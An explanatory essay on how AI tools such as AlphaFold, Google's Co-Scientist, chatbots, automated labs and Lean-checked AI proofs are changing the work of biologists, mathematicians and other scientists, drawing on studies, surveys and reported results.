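Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for experimental results. They found no decline in deposits after AlphaFold 2's release, which suggests that predictions had not replaced experiments. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of this period used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

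One reason is that many structural biologists don't trust the predictions enough to skip experimental validation. *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay critical of the AI industry by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which 29% of respondents said they never had that much trust, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time.

Hill and Stein also consider the less flattering possibility that experts with secure jobs prefer to keep doing what they trained for. If so, the experiments could continue long after they stopped being useful. The leading journals' continued interest counts against this, though editors may also be slow to change. The count ends before the release of AlphaFold 3, so it can't show whether better predictions of binding have replaced more of the work.

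AlphaFold also made many experiments easier. Crystallographers usually get their rough starting model from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, researchers used it for just under half of the crystal structures of proteins with no measurable similarity to any solved protein, and afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting models used in molecular replacement for proteins without a close solved relative, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

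The change began when the predictions came out and was largest where researchers had lacked a starting model, which is good evidence that AlphaFold caused it. But the time saved seems modest. According to the AAUP-NC essay, structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%.

### From first structures to follow-up work

A steady total could hide a fall in some kinds of experiment and a rise in others. Mohnen and Gans checked for this by comparing proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well with proteins it predicts badly, before and after 2021. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with reasonable confidence, and adjusted for factors such as the protein's length and how much scientists had already studied it. The table shows the estimated effect on a protein whose entire prediction is usable, compared with one whose prediction is entirely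 unusable.

| Experimental structures deposited | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins that already had one | +64% |
| Structures showing a protein in a new shape | +41% |
| Structures with a biologically relevant molecule attached | +22% |
| First structure of a protein | −31% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| Structures with a new type of fold | −62% |

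These figures compare two extremes, and few proteins have no usable prediction. The difference between the best-predicted quarter of proteins and the worst-predicted quarter is 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of the same protein. The fall in first structures is uncertain, because part of it began before AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans conclude only that first structures did not increase.

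They argue that AlphaFold has two opposite effects. A good prediction reduces the value of experiments that would mainly reveal a protein's basic shape. It also makes it easier to study experimentally how the protein moves or what it binds to, because researchers can start from the predicted shape. This would explain why researchers did not solve the structures of more new proteins even though AlphaFold had made them easier to solve.

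The estimates compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so they don't mean that the field produced 41% more structures, and Hill and Stein found no such jump in the total. Some of the extra work on well-predicted proteins may have replaced work on badly predicted ones. Without adjustments, deposits rose most for the proteins with the worst predictions. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to cryo-EM, which during the same period was making large proteins and those in cell membranes easier to study. Their result therefore depends on how well they adjusted for the spread of cryo-EM.

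Economists also disagree about whether researchers moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts less well. Qian (2026) compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists turned away from those with very good predictions, especially if few other scientists needed the structures. Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins researchers chose fell by only one point out of 100. The experimental method may explain part of the difference, since Qian's decline is in X-ray work. Mohnen and Gans found no clear increase in X-ray work, but a 68% increase in cryo-EM. The evidence is stronger for a move towards questions about function than for a move towards harder proteins.

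### Which scientists gained

Structural biologists seem to have gained a little on average. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared them with life scientists in other fields. After AlphaFold 2, structural biologists published about as many papers as before, but their new projects received 10% more citations.

The gains went disproportionately to those already well placed. Hill and Stein report Yu's finding that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the gap in citations. In Mohnen and Gans's data, laboratories that had already worked on a protein increased their follow-up structures by 138%, compared with 58% for laboratories new to it. Companies increased theirs by 248% and academic laboratories by 72%, but companies started from less than a tenth of the academic output.

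In a commissioned study, Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 deposited 45% to 49% more structures and published 2.5% more papers. Many of them would probably have been more productive anyway, so comparing users with non-users will exaggerate AlphaFold's benefits.

The effect on newcomers may be less favourable. Yu also found that lead authors on protein-structure papers became more experienced on average after AlphaFold. This could mean that fewer young scientists are entering the field, that they take longer to lead a project, or that experienced scientists are staying active for longer. Counts of papers and structures can't show which explanation is right, or what happened to jobs or pay.

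AlphaFold competed most directly with researchers who were already predicting structures by computer. Cavalli studied academic laboratories in that field after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. According to Hill and Stein, those run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. The clearest change in who does the work was therefore in structure prediction. Experimenters kept their job, since AlphaFold could do only part of it.

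### Biologists who needed the structures

Most biologists who study proteins don't determine structures themselves, and AlphaFold gave them structures they previously had to wait for. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilized, but not how it recognizes sperm. With AlphaFold's help, her team identified three sperm proteins that might together enable this recognition, including one with no known role in reproduction. They then confirmed this by experiment. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) reports that her laboratory lacked the expertise to solve the structure itself.

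Hill and Stein tested whether this happened more widely by comparing proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with those that did. In 2021, AlphaFold provided a lot of new information about the first group but little about the second. The number of papers about the first group, excluding papers on structure itself, rose by 16% to 25% relative to the second. By 2024 the difference had grown to 35% to 40%.

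The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, which makes AlphaFold a plausible cause. But only about 2% of protein papers in 2024 cited any of AlphaFold's three main papers. The rate was about 50% higher for proteins without an earlier structure, as we would expect if AlphaFold was responsible. These citations are still far too few to account for the whole increase, unless most scientists who use the predictions don't cite the papers, which Hill and Stein consider possible.

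Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also conclude that AlphaFold expanded research, since a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after its release. This broadening and the fall in new types of structure seem to conflict, but both may be real if biologists are using predictions to study unfamiliar proteins while experimenters return to familiar ones. In that case, Mohnen and Gans's concern is mainly about future AI, because prediction systems learn from experimental structures and each laboratory has little reason to consider whether its choice of protein will help to train the next system.

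### Why drug discovery did not speed up in proportion

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so many scientists expected AlphaFold to speed up drug discovery. Hill and Stein studied an early step, testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no increase through 2024 in published tests on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold. The estimate is imprecise, and it misses much of the work inside drug companies, which often don't publish their tests.

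The predictions may already be good enough for some of this work. Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery but only if we can trust it* reports that AlphaFold 2's structures worked as well as experimental ones in guiding computer searches for possible drugs, at least for the two proteins tested. Drug developers also have many proteins left to try. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

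A more likely bottleneck is knowing which proteins matter in a disease. Before 2021, researchers had published at least nine times as many papers, on average, about a protein with a known structure as about one without. AlphaFold predicted structures for the neglected proteins, but a drug company still needs evidence from cells and animals that blocking one of them would help a patient. Basic research on these proteins has increased and may eventually provide that evidence.

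Even a perfect protein structure would save only a small part of the time needed to develop a drug. Development typically takes 10 to 15 years, most of it after researchers have chosen the protein to target. If AlphaFold removed a full year from a 12-year project, the drug would arrive about 8% sooner, or less if other work was going on during that year. The first drug to block HIV's protease, a protein the virus needs to replicate, was developed exceptionally fast, but it was approved only in 1995, six years after researchers published the protein's structure. Those researchers already knew why the protein mattered, and regulators sped up their review. At that speed, a drug that began with one of the AlphaFold structures released in July 2021 would reach patients in about 2027.

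## AI-generated hypotheses and the work of testing them

AlphaFold predicts the shape of any protein a biologist asks about, but it doesn't suggest which protein to study or why. AI systems built on large language models now make such suggestions in many fields. They produce hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, so their effect on scientists depends on who chooses which hypotheses to test and who tests them.

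### How Google's Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents that run on Google's Gemini model. A scientist describes her research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, such as which experiments her laboratory is able to do. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
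2. A second acts as a peer reviewer, looking for errors and searching the web to check whether each idea is new.
3. A third compares hypotheses in pairs, by simulating a debate about their merits, and ranks them.
4. A fourth rewrites the leading hypotheses, for example by combining two or simplifying one.
5. A fifth looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them on to the other agents.

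The rewritten hypotheses then join the ranking, and the cycle repeats. The scientist can add criticism or her own ideas at any time.

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, as in chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins a comparison, and more when it beats a highly rated one. On 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran for longer. But Gemini picks the winners, so a high rating shows only that the model favored a hypothesis over others. Experts also ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research problems. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

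### Leukaemia drugs in the laboratory

Google's researchers asked the system to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Existing drugs could reach patients sooner than new ones because doctors already know how safe they are.

Co-Scientist ranked candidates from a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and the researchers showed the top 30 to oncologists. They chose five, preferring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Some of these candidates already had supporting evidence. Binimetinib, for example, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with leukaemia patients, although Co-Scientist proposed using it at a different stage of treatment.

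The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia, even from the laboratory. Experts picked three from the AI's list, and one of them, KIRA6, had an effect. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the viability of one line of leukaemia cells, while a line of non-cancerous cells needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. That gap suggests some dose might kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 would harm the healthy cells before it harmed those. It is also a research compound that no regulator has approved, so it lacks the safety record that makes an existing drug attractive.

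Oncologists chose eight of the drugs the AI proposed, and four of the eight showed activity against cancer cells in a dish. The experiment can't show whether the oncologists improved on the AI's ranking, because only their picks were tested. The researchers also didn't test drugs chosen at random or by oncologists without AI. Many chemicals kill cancer cells in a dish, so without those comparisons the result doesn't show how much the AI helped. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), such results are only laboratory evidence for AI-generated candidates "in expert-guided settings", which seems right. Gottweis and colleagues also warn that success with cells doesn't guarantee success in patients.

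A better-known result concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA carry resistance genes between species of bacteria. Penadés then asked Co-Scientist the same question. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the system returned five explanations within two days, and the first matched the team's unpublished finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter new hosts. New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer.

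DeepMind suggests that having the idea earlier would have saved Penadés years. It might have, if he had trusted the ranking enough to test that explanation first. But he would still have had to do the experiments. His team had already done them, which is the only reason he knew that the first of the five explanations was correct.

### What working scientists use AI for

Three large studies from late 2026 describe more generally how scientists use AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI tools, produced the studies, though Google worked with researchers at MIT. None of the studies measured whether AI led to more discoveries.

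#### Google's survey

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

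Checking the AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. The science journalist Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checks. For a scientist who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the burden is heaviest in the health and life sciences, because checking a prediction there can mean doing an experiment.

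The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and people are poor judges of how much time they save. The backlog figure is also hard to interpret, because a longer list of untested hypotheses matters little if most of them are poor. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

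#### OpenAI's message records

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed 580,186 messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked the AI to carry out research from start to finish in only 0.4% of messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

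About two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and they usually supplied the starting point. ifeng reports that scientists asked for improvements to an idea they already had in 36% of the messages about ideas, and brought a specific question to work on in 35%. In 23%, they asked ChatGPT to propose the question.

Scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about 32% of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. They may also have checked the answers to the other 68%, since the measure misses anyone who read the answer carefully, ran the code or tested the idea in the laboratory. About 45% of 251 survey participants said that checking and correcting the AI's answers limited its value, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

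The same participants estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. They had all applied for the free access, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced that a lottery would decide which eligible applicants got the first places. The lottery would allow a much better study that compares what the winners and losers go on to publish. The losers may have bought access themselves, but that would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

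EconoTimes also reports what participants thought was holding back their research. The most common answer was lack of time or staff, at 52%, followed by lack of money, at 44%. Only 26% named difficulty in validating or reproducing results, even though they could choose up to three answers. Testing takes staff and money, so this doesn't contradict Google's survey. But it suggests that many scientists would benefit from more help at any stage, including those where AI can already provide it.

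#### Anthropic's sessions and scenarios

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. The table compares these sessions with an estimate of how researchers divide their research time. The figures come from 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
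|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for a third of the Claude Code sessions. Chemists and medical researchers made up a smaller share of Claude use than of researchers. In a separate survey, 528 researchers ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysing data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). So scientists use AI most for work it does well, and much less for some of the work they consider most important.

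The sample includes only personal accounts, so it misses scientists who use Claude through a university or company. An AI also sorted the sessions, and in a test on invented conversations it identified the task correctly only 69% of the time and the field 83% of the time.

新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists estimated today's AI, fully used, could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, the same people can do 1/(1 − *s*) times as many studies. That gives 1.4 times as many at 27%, 1.6 at 38% and 2.1 at 52%. Anthropic's more detailed model gives about twice the current output for statistics and computer science. If checking took up a quarter of the time saved, the median figure would fall from 1.6 to 1.4.

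In the economists' most extreme scenario, which they don't present as a forecast, AI does every step that isn't physical, and output in those two fields rises 15- or 16-fold. That implies people would still do about one hour of work in 16. Fields that depend on laboratories would gain much less. If a biologist spends 40% of her research time at the bench, even a perfect AI that can't do bench work could make her at most 2.5 times as productive.

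### The value of choosing well

Choosing which ideas to test matters more when a laboratory has more ideas than it can test. Suppose one idea in ten is right and a laboratory can test ten a year. If it has only ten ideas, it tests them all and finds the right one, regardless of its scientists' judgement. If AI supplies a hundred ideas of the same quality, choosing ten at random still finds one right idea a year on average, but a scientist whose choices are right 30% of the time finds three. She must also design tests that could prove an idea wrong and recognize when a result is misleading.

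The best evidence for this argument is no longer credible. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. It reported that scientists with an AI tool for designing materials discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

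In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. None of its figures can be relied on, including the much-quoted one that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work. The argument that judgement becomes more valuable is older than the paper and may still be correct, but nobody has replaced the measurement that seemed to confirm it.

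The argument also fails if AI is as good at choosing as the scientist. In a test on liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, the Stanford scientist Gary Peltz used his reading and decades of expertise to pick two existing drugs, and Co-Scientist picked three. DeepMind reports that two of the AI's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's did.

This test makes the kind of comparison the leukaemia experiment lacked, but with only five drugs. If two of the five work and the AI picked its three at random, it would include both 30% of the time. The AI's choices also weren't entirely its own, since Gottweis and colleagues report that experts selected the three biological targets from its top-ranked proposals. So the test gives only weak reason to doubt that experts choose better than AI. The next section covers larger tests of AI's research judgement.

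Codreanu told Gamble that he is optimistic about AI scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The difficulty is deciding how much each score should count. One idea may be easy to test but minor, while another may be expensive to test and will probably fail, but would matter a great deal if right. A more accurate AI could improve the estimates, but someone would still have to decide how much risk a laboratory should take, though that doesn't require many people.

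### Automated laboratories

Cheaper testing would weaken the argument in another way. If the laboratory in the example could test all hundred ideas, it would find all ten that were right, and skill at choosing which to test would not matter. Automated laboratories are an attempt to make this possible. Robots mix, heat and measure samples while software decides what to try next.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by about 40%. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making the protein, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used each round of results to plan the next. People chose the goal and prepared the materials, but they didn't have to choose which mixtures to test. The problem suited this approach unusually well because each test was small and quick and a machine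 could measure the result.

Most experiments are harder to automate. James Zou of Stanford, who builds AI systems that do research, told Hall that automated laboratories are "still fairly limited" and mostly do some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be too expensive for many scientists. DeepMind is investing in such a laboratory and wants governments to fund more, but it acknowledges that automation can't make cells grow faster. The longest tests of a drug are trials in patients.

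Even where robots can do the experiment, somebody must interpret the result correctly. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Its software chose the recipes and interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The software had often mistaken a known compound with partly disordered atoms for a new compound with ordered atoms.

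The robots had made testing faster, but it took experienced chemists to notice that the results were wrong. Interpretation may not always need people, though, because the A-Lab's software is now old and newer systems do more of this work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse that suggests biology experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. Robin took over much of the thinking from scientists, who still carried out the experiments.

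### More papers on fewer topics

Choosing well also matters for science as a whole, because many scientists may ask similar AI systems and get similar ideas. In a 2026 Nature study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million natural science papers from the past four decades. They identified the papers that used AI methods and compared the careers of scientists who adopted AI with the careers of similar scientists who didn't.

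Brown (2026) reports in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. They also progressed from junior to senior researcher about a year sooner. But the range of topics was about 5% narrower in papers that used AI than in other papers. James Evans, one of the study's researchers, told Brown that AI attracts scientists to fields that already have large datasets, which may draw money and people away from newer fields without them.

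The career advantage is probably exaggerated. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI in the first place, just as the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. The narrowing is small, and it doesn't have to affect science as a whole if enough scientists keep working on other topics. AlphaFold even seems to have encouraged research on neglected proteins. But if AI users get more citations and earlier promotions, other scientists have a strong reason to follow them.

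Most of the papers also predate chatbots. For most of the period, using AI meant training software to find patterns in large datasets. A language model can suggest an idea in a field with hardly any data, so it might broaden research instead. Most scientists in Google's survey said AI had broadened research agendas in their field, but nearly half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Evans wants funders to pay for collecting data in neglected fields and to keep supporting scientists whose questions AI can't yet help with.

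## Mathematics and AI research, where much of the checking is done by computer

A biologist with a hundred AI-generated hypotheses has to test them in a laboratory, but a mathematician can sometimes have a computer check an AI's proof within a day. AI researchers share some of this advantage, because their experiments are computer programs, many of which produce a score. If biologists remain necessary because testing is slow, mathematicians and AI researchers should be easier to replace.

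### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for one another and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language that a computer can check. One such language, Lean, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

In Lean, for example, a number is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes them as *r* + *r* and *s* + *s* and gives *r* + *s* as half of their sum. Lean then checks that (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*) equals the sum. A small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

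If a mathematician doubts a step that Lean has accepted, she is almost certainly mistaken, so her review won't make a checked proof more or less accurate. Doctors have nothing like Lean's kernel, so a doctor who overrules an AI may never find out whether she was right.

Lean can only confirm the statement that somebody typed in, though. If a definition is wrong, the proof may be valid and still not establish what people think it does. A Lean proof can also differ from the accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an analysis of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who did the analysis, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. When that happens, the theorem still holds, but people who study the paper may be learning an argument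 that doesn't work.

Some mathematicians already wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluids with Lean-verified proofs in September and held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below a number *x*. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which here is 1,000. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives the usual statement, which is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a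 function that encodes the primes, have real part 1/2.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered Claude towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

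The work took months of repeated, expert-guided attempts, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarizes. How much the guidance mattered is hard to say. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to solve the same problem but had proved something new about the zeta function along the way. The failure suggests Claude needed Alpöge's guidance, but the November proof came from internal models that may simply have been better.

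Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had checked four things, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had happened to list eight days earlier as the tests for any AI-written proof:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted.
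2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Checking the proof required human judgement about number theory mainly at the first step, which experts had completed before the proof existed, and the rest was computing. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that one independent checking program went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line every five seconds would need about twelve working years. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks using Anthropic's own Claude Code. This isn't a concern because the AI only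 ran ordinary programs and did not judge the proof itself, and other people got the same results.

A second proof shows how slow the traditional method is. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. So AI is also taking over some of the checking of proofs that nobody has put into Lean.

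The computer did not provide an explanation. Alpöge at first wrote that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this had been a joke (Imperatrice, *« C’était une blague »*, 2026), though he admitted that his code was full of rubbish. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that one too (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, but still a lot of code to learn an idea from. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

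### A faster way to find minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to add links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. This always works, but sorting the links takes longer than reading through them once.

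Computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could always find the tree in linear time, meaning in a number of steps at most proportional to the number of links. An algorithm that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 came very close. It exceeds linear time only by a very slowly growing factor, which stays below five for any network anyone could build. Closing that gap matters for theory but will hardly make anyone's software faster.

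Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm on 23 November 2026. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Aaronson discusses the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and says that such use of AI has become standard in the field.

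By this account, the AI did the work for which theorists have traditionally earned their reputations, and the experts did the work of a good editor and referee. It is unclear how long experts will keep even that role. Lean can already verify a proof once somebody has formalized it, and the shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests that simplifying can also go quickly.

Other papers from the same month divide the work differently:

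- For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the main ideas in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. They then verified that the content was correct and original.
- *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) is about finding many spanning trees in one network. The researchers had already proved a result that gave nearly as many trees as they wanted, and they asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could be improved. The AI suggested that they could get all of them and offered an approach. They studied it and then built a proof with a substantially different structure.

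All of this rests on the researchers' own accounts. They have some reason to exaggerate their own part, which makes the statement by Khanna and his colleagues more credible than most. In the paper on many spanning trees, the AI's most valuable contribution may have been identifying what was true, because people search much harder for a proof when they have good reason to think one exists.

### Hundreds of solved problems

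These results came at a time when open problems were being resolved much faster than before. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute search, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so they do not explain the increase.

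OpenAI released the largest batch on 6 October, with results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000, so its model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The computing for each result would cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, less than a mathematician's weekly salary.

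Only 42% of the 372 papers came with a complete Lean proof. That left more than 200 for people to check by hand or for someone to translate into Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean tests on many of the others. So checking each formal proof took little effort, but mathematicians still had a backlog, as laboratory scientists do.

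### Judging people when papers are easy to write

For most of the history of mathematics, a paper that solved a hard problem was good evidence that its author understood the problem. Conferences and hiring committees relied on this. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because that evidence has weakened. Its committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

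Under the experimental rules for 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, up from about 800 at each of the two previous editions. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get less than half as much of their time.

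The limit of five reduces the load on reviewers, but only by restraining the most prolific authors. The video tests authors' understanding, but not very strictly, because they can rehearse a script that AI wrote. Public submissions may do more, since authors risk embarrassment if they put their names to something they can't defend.

Some theorists also want to change hiring. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A conversation is a better test than a video because the committee can ask a question the candidate hasn't prepared for. The cut-off date would put new researchers at a disadvantage. It implies that older papers are more reliable evidence of ability, which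 is probably true, but a candidate who finishes her doctorate in 2027 will have few of them.

If committees adopt the proposal, a mathematician who proves ten theorems with AI will have no advantage over one who proves three and can explain them well. Employers would pay for understanding that they had assessed directly instead of inferring it from theorems. That makes sense only if they still have a use for people who understand mathematics, and mathematicians disagree about what those people would be useful for.

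### What mathematicians think is left for them

One answer comes from the mathematician Bill Thurston, whom Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy*: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He found it while preparing a conference talk and only had time to add an informal remark to the last slide. He writes in his subtitle that AI could destroy mathematics "and barely touch it", meaning that it could destroy the system that rewards people for proving things first.

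In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do new things, some useful outside mathematics. In one example reported by The Decoder, OpenAI published a counterexample in May to a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946, and a week later human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

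Aaronson acknowledges a weakness in this, since people could leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. AI does reuse ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick of his that replaces one kind of geometric object with another. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. He was stunned, partly because he had been using the trick in unexpected places himself.

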